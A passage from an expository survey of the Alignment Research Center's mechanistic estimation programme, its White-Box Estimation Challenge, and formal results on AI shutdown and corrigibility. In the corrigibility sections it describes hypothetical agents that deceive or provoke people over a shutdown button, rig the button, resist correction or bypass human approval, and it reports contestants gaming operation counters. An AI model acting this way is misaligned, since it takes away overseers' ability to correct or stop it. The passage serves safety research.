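Mechanistic estimators may therefore choose inputs at random, although the center had earlier proposed, as a rough test, that they avoid random sampling. They may also be badly wrong. Mathematicians have proved that the scores average out to nearly zero, but nobody has proved that they behave as if they were independent. According to the account, if such a presumption of independence fails, some argument that explains the failure can go into π.

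The rule doesn't specify which arguments π may contain. If π explains why a network ignores all but the first ten of its 100 input bits, one run gives the output for 2⁹⁰ inputs, and the center accepts this as mechanistic. But π might instead merely claim that 100 listed inputs are representative. G could then extrapolate from them because of something in its explanation, even though this would still be sampling. A definition would have to distinguish these two kinds of claim.

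Other descriptions don't define "mechanistic" precisely either. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, an outside researcher's notes, describes it as something that "feels pretty different from sampling" and suggests judging borderline cases by whether they help with the center's later goals. A summary of Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk by one of the center's researchers, suggests that the principle might supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. It can't do so while it contains the undefined word. The center says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the statement to guide their work. That may be enough for a research programme, but a well-posed conjecture needs a definition.

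One way to avoid the word "mechanistic" is to require a clear improvement over random sampling, since sampling itself cannot meet that requirement. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this for a simple kind of network with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They prove that, for small enough errors, their estimator is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

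A conjecture that demanded this would be false for some networks. Suppose a circuit's output depends only on its first ten input bits, and its 1,024 possible outputs show no pattern. With 512 runs, random sampling typically misses the average output by 2.2 percentage points. An estimator that knows which bits matter can check 512 of the 1,024 cases, guess one half for the others, and typically be off by about 1.1 points. No explanation of the circuit's structure would reduce the error much further, because the remaining outputs are in effect random. The center therefore asks only that an estimator match random sampling in general.

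### Explanations as cheap as training

Like the no-coincidence conjecture, *Random context* does not guarantee that anyone can find the explanation. The center therefore has another version, called "train and explain", in which a training algorithm T turns a string of random bits s, the seed, into parameters. The seed supplies the randomness for the network's starting weights and for the choice of training data at each step.

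- *Train and explain*: for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed s into an explanation, takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and makes G meet the conditions of *Random context*, with the errors and variances averaged over s as well as c.

If E took exactly as long as T, a developer would pay twice as much for training. The center considers this a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

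The explaining algorithm receives the seed, so it can follow all of training instead of studying only the finished network. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives a cryptographic reason for providing the seed. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, a good π might exist that nobody could find from the weights alone, although an observer who had watched the structure form would already know it.

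*Train and explain* implies *Random context*, because if some network had no good explanation, a training algorithm that always produced that network would have no good explaining algorithm. Whether the reverse holds depends on what "algorithm" means. If E can be a different program for each size of network, with no limit on its length, it can be a table that lists a good π for every seed. With 64-bit seeds the table has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows, but looking up one row takes very little time. *Random context* would then imply *Train and explain*, and the requirement to find π efficiently would add nothing. To prevent this, the wording must require one fixed program for networks of every size or limit the program's length. The center expects E to work within any time or memory limits that apply to T, and a memory limit would exclude the table.

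### Explanations that nobody can check

The verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture has to reject nearly all random circuits whatever explanation it receives, but the matching sampling principle does not require G to detect a false π. The center considers this acceptable, at least in *Train and explain*, because the developer runs the explaining algorithm and the error condition already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs.

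It also argues that some useful facts have no short proof. Suppose each setting of 30 bits of parameters gives an unrelated random function from 20 bits to one bit. The average output of such a function typically differs from 50% by about 0.05 percentage points. If training tries all roughly one billion settings and keeps the one whose average is furthest from 50%, that average will be off by about 0.3 points. The explaining algorithm can detect that training searched for an extreme case and report this in π. But it has no short proof that the average is this far from 50%, because the function has no structure that would account for the difference.

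About 28,000 random tests have a typical error of 0.3 percentage points, so with more tests than that, random testing does better than an estimator that guesses 50%. The center suggests that having to verify everything in π would multiply G's running time by the length of θ. In this example, G would need 30 times as many runs, or about 840,000, which is most of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. For a network with a billion parameters, the factor would be at least a billion, and the center doubts that this much computation would be feasible.

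The center admits that letting π report unexplained luck fits awkwardly with the idea that π describes only structure. Doing so comes close to the original loophole, in which π contained the answer. The random context still limits what π can include. With 100-bit contexts, π can include the claim that a network's overall average is unusually high, but it has no room for a separate claim about each of the 10³⁰ contexts that G might face.

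## Toy instances: how small a case can be and still test the idea

The matching sampling principle covers every architecture and every setting of its parameters, so nobody is likely to prove it in one step. The Alignment Research Center has instead been working through toy instances, each of which keeps only part of the principle.

Working through a small case shows whether anyone can apply the definitions. In the fork with four outcomes, for example, a few lines of arithmetic give the power of each state. A small case can also expose a bad statement with little work. Two policies were enough to refute the original theorem about reward hacking on finite sets of policies, and a single three-bit gate was enough to show that the no-coincidence conjecture needs n to be large. Because researchers can settle a small case, they can test a method on it before they try something harder.

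Some cases are too easy to be useful. For circuits with n = 10, a verifier can check every relevant input without any explanation, so its success is no evidence about whether larger circuits have short explanations. A large case can also be too easy if it lacks the feature that makes people doubt the general claim, because the doubters would already accept it and a proof would give them no reason to change their minds.

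### Triangles in random graphs

Before turning to circuits, the center tried the no-coincidence principle on graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Take three groups of n points, and connect each pair of points from different groups independently with probability 1/√n. A triangle has one corner in each group. With n = 10,000, the probability is 1%, and a random graph has about three million lines and a million triangles. The triangle count has a standard deviation of about 2,000.

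Having more than n^1.75 triangles, or ten million in this case, would put a graph about 4,500 standard deviations above the average. The formal version raises the exponent slightly, so that for large n we should not expect even one of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have so many triangles by luck:

- *Triangles*: for every ε > 0 there is a linear-time verifier V such that (a) for every sufficiently large graph with at least n^(1.75+ε) triangles, some π no longer than a constant multiple of the number of lines makes V accept, and (b) the probability that any π makes V accept a random graph tends to zero as n grows.

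Linear time means the number of steps is at most a constant multiple of the number of lines. If V had polynomial time, it could count the triangles, and the statement would be trivially true.

The statement is true even with the time limit. For example, suppose we choose 250 points from each group and connect every pair of chosen points from different groups. This adds more than 15 million triangles but increases the number of lines by only about 6%. π can list the 750 points, and V can confirm in one pass that all 62,500 pairs between the first two lists are connected, when only 625 would be expected by chance.

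One can prove the general claim by showing that every large excess of triangles has a similar cause. We give each point in the first two groups a weight, so that the squared weights in each group add up to 1. For each line between the two groups, we multiply the weights at its ends. We then add up these products and subtract the total expected if the lines were spread evenly. In a random graph, no choice of weights makes the result much larger than 2n^0.25, which is 20 for n = 10,000. In the graph with the cluster of 750 points, equal weights on the cluster's points and zero on the rest give about 250.

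A standard matrix inequality then limits the number of triangles. If the graph has ordinary numbers of lines and two-step paths, and no choice of weights gives an unusual result, it has at most about n^0.25 × n^0.75 × n^0.75 = n^1.75 triangles, up to a constant factor. A graph with many more must break one of these conditions. V can count the lines and two-step paths itself, and π can supply the weights.

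A single kind of explanation covers every case, so the center concluded that graphs were not a rich enough setting. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result from triangles to longer loops and to permanents. To compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, choose one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. No efficient method is known for computing permanents exactly, yet unusual permanents turned out to have easy explanations. A toy instance can therefore be too easy to test the idea even when it involves a very hard calculation.

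The graph setting keeps the worst-case requirement and the explanation but drops computation. People who doubt the no-coincidence conjecture worry about circuits that combine their inputs in ways that hide the reason for the circuits' behavior. A graph is a list of edges and does not combine inputs, so the triangle result does not address that doubt.

### Random half-spaces

The center's first problem under the matching sampling principle was to estimate what fraction of all directions in n-dimensional space lie in all of k random half-spaces. Each half-space is defined by a random vector v and contains every x for which the dot product v · x is at least zero. The estimate must be at least as accurate as one made by sampling directions with the same amount of computation. The problem is the same as estimating how often a very simple one-layer neural network outputs all zeros.

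The problem is too easy with two or three vectors because an exact formula exists. For two vectors of length 1 with dot product ρ, the fraction is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For example, vectors at an angle of 60° have ρ = 0.5, so the fraction is one third. Four or more vectors have no such simple formula in general.

The center's method builds up a polynomial by adding one vector at a time, and two vectors are enough to show how it works. Only the direction of x matters, so we can draw x from a normal distribution. The function that is 1 when x is in the first half-space and 0 otherwise jumps as z = v₁ · x passes zero. The straight line that best fits this jump is 0.5 + 0.399z. Multiplying the line by the same kind of function for the second vector and averaging over x gives 1/4 + 0.159ρ, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. This estimates the probability that x is in both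 half-spaces. At 60° the estimate is 0.330, close to the exact 0.333.

Take two random unit vectors in 100 dimensions and estimate the probability that a random Gaussian input has a positive dot product with both. The two vectors' dot product with each other, ρ, is typically about 0.1 in size, positive or negative. If we ignore ρ and guess 1/4, our estimate is about as accurate as one from 740 random samples. The straight-line estimate, 1/4 + ρ/(2π), is about as accurate as one from 19 million.

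With more vectors, the method multiplies the current polynomial by the next jump, replaces the product with the best-fitting polynomial of degree at most d, and repeats. At the end it computes the polynomial's average exactly. In n dimensions, d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most the number of samples the method has to match. Matching a million samples in 100 dimensions requires degree 3, and a polynomial of that degree has about 177,000 coefficients. Fitting polynomials in the obvious way takes time proportional to the square of the number of samples, which is too slow. The center reduced this to time roughly proportional to the number of samples by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a family designed for normal distributions.

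The same approach works for estimating how often random assignments satisfy a random logical formula, and for estimating the permanent of a matrix of random +1s and −1s. The Alignment Research Center has since developed it into fairly general methods for estimating the average of a product of random functions.

This instance tests whether a deductive method can match sampling when there is no structure to discover, and it was far from obvious that one could. It does not test explanations, because the "network" has no parameters and the vectors serve as the random context, so π is empty. When the center described the solution in 2025, it had no general method for vectors drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution. It also did not know whether its approach could handle vectors chosen by a learning algorithm, or whether those would need an explanation.

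### Wide networks with random weights

The next instance was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues consider networks with n inputs, n neurons in each hidden layer and independent, normally distributed weights. Their estimator receives the weights of one such network and must estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

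The method, cumulant propagation, calculates summary statistics called cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before, without running any inputs through the network. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe how several neurons vary together beyond what their covariances imply, and are zero for a normal distribution.

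A tiny network shows the steps:

1. Start with the inputs. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each with average 0 and variance 1.
2. Apply the weights. If the first neuron computes x₁ and the second computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.6. This step is exact.
3. Apply the activation function. After ReLU, each neuron has average 0.399 and variance 0.341, and their covariance is 0.180.
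4. Repeat for the next layer. A neuron that subtracts the second result from the first has average 0 and variance 2 × 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322.
5. Read off the output. If this last neuron were normally distributed, its average after ReLU would be 0.399 × √0.322, or 0.227.

The true answer is 0.178. Ignoring the covariance would have given 0.329, so tracking it removes about two thirds of the error. The rest comes from the last neuron not being normally distributed, which higher-order cumulants would correct for. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, which makes it closer to normal.

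The estimator tracks cumulants up to some order K. Wu and colleagues show that its squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ for large network width n, so widening the network reduces the error more when K is higher. Higher orders also require tracking more values, since a layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 pairs and about 16.8 million triples. For K of 3 or more, they found a compressed way to store the highest-order cumulants that saves a factor of about n.

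The estimator handles repeated neurons separately, a choice that came from the error analysis. In a network of width n, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, so an approximation that drops higher powers of the covariance gets better as the network widens. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink. When Wu and colleagues removed the separate handling, the error stopped falling with width.

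Their main theorem, in the version that beats sampling, is:

- *Random weights*: for every fixed number of layers and every choice of polynomial activation functions, there is an estimator such that, for every error level ε(n) that is at most of order 1/n and at least some fixed power of 1/n, its squared error, averaged over random weights, is at most of order ε² and its running time is at most of order n/ε².

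Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² for the same error, so the estimator is faster by a factor of order n. The condition on ε requires an error small enough that sampling would need on the order of n² runs, or about 65,000 at width 256. When a larger error is acceptable, a simpler version of the estimator still matches sampling.

Wu and colleagues ran their experiments with ReLU, which is not a polynomial and so falls outside the theorem. They compared the estimators with a reference average from about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the compressed versions were about 10 to 100 times more accurate than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, they were about 1,000 times more accurate. With eight, the estimators did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count operations, and the existing code spends most of its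 running time on steps that make up a small share of the operations.

The method also did well on rare events. The researchers replaced the last activation function with a test for whether a neuron exceeded 3, so the average output became a probability. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples take, the estimator had a typical error below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. For events this rare, sampling with the same computation does worse than always guessing zero. An estimator could therefore satisfy the matching sampling principle by guessing zero in such cases, so this result goes further than the principle requires.

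### What random weights leave out

The theorem treats depth as a constant, so the width beyond which the estimator beats sampling may depend on the depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of one run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth could multiply the error by 16 when K is 4. They do not know whether any deductive method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or for a network of fixed width as the required error shrinks to zero.

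The guarantee also holds only on average over random weights. All the weights are part of the random context, as the vectors were in the half-space problem, so there is again no π. Training does not choose weights at random, so it could end up with a rare setting on which the estimator fails.

The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to train models directly against estimates of how often they would cause a catastrophe. In the same paper, Wu and colleagues made a first attempt at this kind of training, using the estimator's output to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimator may have become less accurate as the smaller network's weights stopped being random.

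The Alignment Research Center argues that random cases might still matter. Suppose that any structure that would mislead an estimator also makes a program compressible, meaning that a much shorter program can quickly rebuild and run it. Then π could be a compressed version with no such structure left, and an estimator that handles every incompressible program could work from π. The hope is that a method that succeeds on random programs will also succeed on all incompressible ones.

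There is some reason to believe this, because if a method fails on one program in a million, we can identify a failing program by its position in the list of failures, which saves about 20 bits. But compiling that list could take far too long, and the argument requires a compressed program that rebuilds the original quickly. The center also says it is unclear whether an explaining algorithm could find the compressed program during training. Even if both steps worked, the argument would need a solution for an architecture that can run any program. The center proposes random recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, as a test and expects them to be much harder than MLPs.

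### Training one layer

The center's first serious attempt at trained networks was a two-layer MLP with a very wide, random first layer, where training adjusts only the second layer. First, for every setting of the second layer, an estimator given a good π must match sampling on average over the first layer's random weights. Second, when the second layer comes from ordinary training, an algorithm that sees the full record of training must produce π in linear time.

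Cumulant propagation should fail if training makes the network's output, before the last activation function, close to the product of four inputs. The product has mean 0, variance 1 and a third-order cumulant of 0, so an estimator that stopped at third order would treat it as a normal variable, but its fourth-order cumulant is 78. Such a large high-order cumulant would be very unlikely in a wide random network.

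The center's alternative is to write this output as a polynomial in the inputs and put the polynomial's coefficients into π. π has enough room if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples to be matched. The center also believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside training. To get the average output, the estimator must add up an infinite series of combinations of the coefficients. When the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to do this by brute force. For less extreme sizes, the center had made only partial progress when it described the problem in 2025, and needed a way to recognise which terms were too small to matter.

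Unlike the earlier estimation problems, this one requires an explanation. It still leaves out training of the first layer, networks with more layers, and hidden layers about as wide as the input. A solution would show that explanations can work when training changes only the part of a network that combines random features.

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* called good estimation for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models". The center plans to start with a network's random initial weights, then work out how to adapt the estimate after each step of training. It considers even its work on random weights unfinished, because its methods break down as networks get deeper.

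### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

To improve on that starting point, the center and the contest platform AIcrowd turned the random-network problem into a public competition. Contestants submit a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. According to AIcrowd, the score is the average squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, or by one half if the program uses less than half, and lower scores are better.

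The organisers changed the networks from round to round, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) set out:

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Budget per network, in arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
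| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | about 2.2 × 10¹² |

Every round has a compute budget equal to roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The prizes total $150,000, two thirds of it for Phase 2.

The score covers the parts of the matching sampling principle that a computer can measure, accuracy and running time, but not the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, though the Alignment Research Center said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The center also set aside separate prizes for the ideas that most improve its understanding. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), it expresses less interest in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models.

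The operation count is a proxy for computation, and contestants can game it. The Alignment Research Center warned at the start that the counting software was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in memory, and made contestants responsible for making sure their programs did not do this. In Phase 1, contestants could also run code outside the counter, and the organisers converted its running time into operations. Phase 2 bans nearly all such code and automatically checks every submission.

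A program can also take a shortcut if the test networks are known. The last layers of 50 networks of width 256 have only 12,800 averages between them, so a program could store them all and look up the answers for any network it recognised. The first draft of the matching sampling principle had the same loophole, because π contained the answer. The organisers' final ranking uses new random networks that no contestant has seen, which is similar to the center's repair. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but a varying number on the public ones. This is suspicious but does not prove that the entry stored answers.

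By AIcrowd's account, the leading methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. For example, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set of points spread very evenly over a sphere. It scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. In the center's terms it is still sampling, because it treats the outputs at the chosen points as representative of the rest.

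*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, which the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) compiled with help from a language model, is the fullest account of the methods. One of the stronger entries it covers, from a group called Team Puffi, ran a set of points through the network and corrected the result with a cumulant-style calculation. It scored about 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, seven times better than ordinary sampling. The team also submitted a purely mechanistic estimator. Its error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of the center's method with K = 3, but it scored about 2.5 times worse than ordinary sampling.

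According to the census, one contestant used the infinite-width limit to prove that, in 32-layer networks, no set of up to 66,048 fixed sample points with non-negative weights can improve on one known arrangement by more than about 0.02%. Further progress would have to come from evaluation that takes less compute, negative weights, points that depend on the network, or a different kind of method.

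Two entries scored far better than any published technique could explain, and both disappeared from the public leaderboard when the organisers rescored it. jamesrahenry notes that the organisers removed them without explaining how they worked.

These results count against the center's expectation only for narrow, deep networks, and only for the methods that contestants found in about six weeks. They fit the conjectured error of (L/n)ᴷ, since Phase 1 had the largest ratio of depth to width. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. With K = 3, this lowers the conjectured bound on the error by a factor of 512. If mechanistic methods win Phase 2, that will be evidence about these wider, shallower networks, and the question will still be open for the networks in Phase 1.

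There are early signs that the change has helped. In September, one contestant reported that a Phase 2 entry, which appears to carry summary statistics from layer to layer, had a squared error of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ on eight public networks using a quarter of the budget. By a rough calculation, ordinary sampling with the full budget would have an error of around 10⁻⁶. AIcrowd had not announced the Phase 1 winners when it opened Phase 2. Phase 2 submissions close on 17 October 2026, and a contestant's forum post says the Phase 2 winners will be announced on 15 November.

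## One intuition, several inequivalent statements: an AI that accepts being switched off

The Alignment Research Center's toy instances are all pieces of one principle, but since 2015 several groups have separately formalised the sentence "a well-designed AI would not resist being switched off", using different objects and quantifiers. Some of their versions are theorems, some are false, and a few of the theorems seem at first to contradict each other.

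A switched-off agent can rarely achieve its goal. This is the usual reason for doubting the sentence, and it is also the reasoning behind the power-seeking theorems. The sentence is also vague. "Well-designed" could describe a utility function, a learning algorithm or a set of preferences. "Resist" could mean disabling a button, talking people out of pressing it, or building a second machine that has no button. The sentence also leaves open whether the AI should obey anyone at all, including someone who is making a mistake.

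### Five demands on a utility function

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they study shutdown as a small case of this. In their model the agent acts, people press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N, their first attempt at writing down their goals, and a second function U_S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five desiderata:

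1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose U_N is 10 in normal operation and people will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can deceive them, which lowers the probability to 0.1 and reduces U_N by 1. If shutting down scores 2, the agent's expected score is 6 if it leaves people alone and 8.3 if it deceives them. Now suppose shutting down scores 20 and the agent can provoke people into pressing the button, which raises the probability to 0.9 and also reduces U_N by 1. Its expected score is then 15 if it leaves them alone and 18.9 if it provokes them.

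In this example, only scores between 7.75 and 10.25 remove both incentives, and the range narrows towards 10 as the agent loses less by manipulating. Soares and colleagues prove in general that too low a score rewards preventing a press and too high a score rewards causing one. They note that an agent with too high a score might do harm on purpose so that people would switch it off.

### Utility indifference

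A score that is right today can be wrong tomorrow, for example if the agent wins a lottery and has more to lose. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection, and asked what would change if the AI were indifferent. Soares and colleagues turn this idea into a score that adjusts itself. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives U_S plus a correction

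f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example, leaving people alone is worth 10 and deceiving them is worth 9, so the agent leaves them alone. The theorem is:

- *Indifference*: for every U_N and U_S, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and before that it takes the action with the highest expected U_N given that nobody presses it.

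This satisfies the first desideratum but not the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey shutdown commands would take a little extra time, which lowers U_N slightly. The agent will not spend that time, no matter how heavily U_S penalizes machines that can't be stopped, because the correction cancels the penalty.

The second and third desiderata fail too, because of the words "given that nobody presses it". Soares and colleagues consider an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected payoff, given that nobody presses the button, is 10, and it builds the arm. It would do so even if building the arm reduced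 its payoff by 4. By the same reasoning, it would remove a mechanism that pressed the button after heads. An agent that cannot reach its button might plan to do something destructive after any disappointing outcome, so that people would press the button for it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines another variant of the correction, in which the shutdown reward equals the reward the agent expected once it had reached the button. The agent may still take a route that avoids the button, and if it is kept exactly indifferent, its choice of action is often undefined.

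Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that meets all five desiderata. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports agents that meet them, using a different agent model. It also describes an agent that provably meets all five and a sixth but is still less corrigible than one would like. So proving that some agent meets these desiderata would not settle whether the original sentence holds.

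### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, choose a learning algorithm as their object instead of a utility function. People sometimes interrupt the algorithm during training, and the worry is that it will learn from the lost reward to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the button. Roughly, their definition is:

- *Safe interruptibility*: as training goes on, the algorithm's behaviour converges to what would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it.

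They prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already has this property, and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, needs only an easy change to have it.

Suppose a robot can sort parcels indoors, which earns 6, or walk to the yard door and fetch a parcel, which earns 10. Half the time, someone at the door makes it turn back, which earns 0. Sarsa estimates the value of being at the door from what the robot actually does there, so its estimate is 5 and the robot stays indoors. Q-learning uses the best action available there, even if people often prevent it, so its estimate is 10 and the robot keeps walking to the door, where people can stop it.

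The result depends on treating an interruption as a change to the robot's action. If someone at the door instead cuts the power after the robot has chosen to fetch the parcel, the interruption is part of the environment. Fetching then earns 5 on average, and Q-learning also learns to stay indoors.

The definition also covers only the end of training. *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, an online notebook marked as outdated, points out that interruptions may still influence the algorithm before then. If people happen to stop the robot on its first twenty trips, it will have no evidence that fetching parcels is worth anything and will prefer to sort indoors for a while. This is one reason the proofs limit how often interruptions may occur.

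Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to ideal reinforcement learners that no computer could run, provided the environment is deterministic and computable. If such an agent does not accept interruptions, the reason is not a lack of intelligence.

### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason to disable its off switch or to protect it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for a positive reason to keep the switch working. Their robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it.

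Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot knows only the probabilities.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational, informed human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

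Waiting is best because the human blocks exactly the bad action. The general theorem is:

- *Off-switch game*: for every belief the robot could have about the action's value, if the human knows the value and chooses rationally, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off. If the robot thinks the value could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

This includes robots that are almost certain they are right. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting has an expected value of 9.7 and waiting 9.9.

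The result depends on the premise that the human's choice is linked to the action's value. Suppose the human instead decides by tossing a coin. Waiting then gives the robot an average of −2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so waiting is worth −1 and the robot does better by switching itself off. Whatever the odds, waiting is never better than both alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which also switches machines off at random.

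Neither the robot's uncertainty nor its concern for the human's utility would be enough on its own to make it accept being switched off. Soares and colleagues had described an agent that is unsure what people want and still resists correction. Its programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, thinking that people can always tell the agent when they are dissatisfied. The agent experiments to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists when people try to stop it from drugging them. The off-switch game excludes this agent by assuming that the robot's payoff is the human's true utility.

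### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the right decision with probability q, whatever the stakes. In the example, waiting is then worth 14q − 8, which is 4.6 if the human is right 90% of the time. If the human is right less than 4/7 of the time (about 57%), the robot switches itself off.

A more confident robot bypasses the human. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, it will wait only for a human who is right more than about 98% of the time. If the human is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 8.9 and acting without waiting is worth 9.7. So the claim that the robot always waits is false if the human can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot is sometimes right not to wait. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it should not give the toddler an off switch.

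They also consider a more realistic human, who errs more often when less is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the human allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so waiting is worth about 3.4. When β is above about 55, waiting has a negative value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and other kinds of human error.

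Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that if designers try to make the robot wait by keeping it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, the robot becomes less useful. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

The robot also must have no better source of information than the human. Suppose it could disable its switch and run a test that reveals the action's value but lowers its payoff by 1. Doing this would be worth 5, more than the 4.6 from waiting for a human who is right 90% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this as a limitation of the model.

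Neth (2025), cited in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) for pushback on this approach, questions the step from uncertainty to deference. Even if the human is perfect, two premises can be doubted. First, the proof, like the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and expects to update its beliefs correctly. An agent with another decision rule may prefer not to learn. Second, the robot must believe that the human's answer reveals what the human wants. If it thinks the answer is equally likely to be fully reliable or no better than a coin toss, it expects the human to be right 75% of the time. The robot in the example then still waits, but the robot that is 99% confident acts at once.

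### An AI that knows something the human does not

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human is still rational, and both players still want the same outcome.

In the File Deletion Game, an AI helps a human delete files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff for running the code, and the payoff for not running it is 0.

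| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. The two can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, and the average payoff is now 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies, and in it the AI bypasses the human half the time. The general result splits in two:

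- *Equal knowledge*: for every game in which the AI has no relevant information beyond what the human has, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits.
- *Private information*: for every game, some optimal pair of policies has the AI always wait.

Garber and colleagues prove *Equal knowledge*, and the File Deletion Game is a counterexample to *Private information*. The AI in this game has the right goals, so bypassing the human is not evidence that it is misaligned. But an outside observer could not easily tell it apart from an AI that bypasses people for bad reasons.

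An AI may wait less often when the human knows more, as a variant of the game shows. The operating system may now be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Code A has payoffs of +1, −2 and +3 on these versions, and code B has payoffs of −5, +3 and +3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI's optimal policy is to wait every time, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, the optimal policy is to run code A without asking and wait only on code B, which gives an average of 4/3.

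This is because waiting also gives the human information. A human on version 1.1 should approve code B and refuse code A, but can't see which code it is. If the AI waits for approval only on code B, the human knows that any request is for code B.

Garber and colleagues also find games in which giving the AI less information makes it wait less. If the AI can send the human everything it has observed, always waiting is again optimal. But when the AI can send only a limited set of messages, allowing it one more possible message takes it, in some games, from always waiting to almost never waiting.

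### Preferences about the button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) makes preferences his objects. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. In Thorstad's restatement, the theorem has six assumptions:

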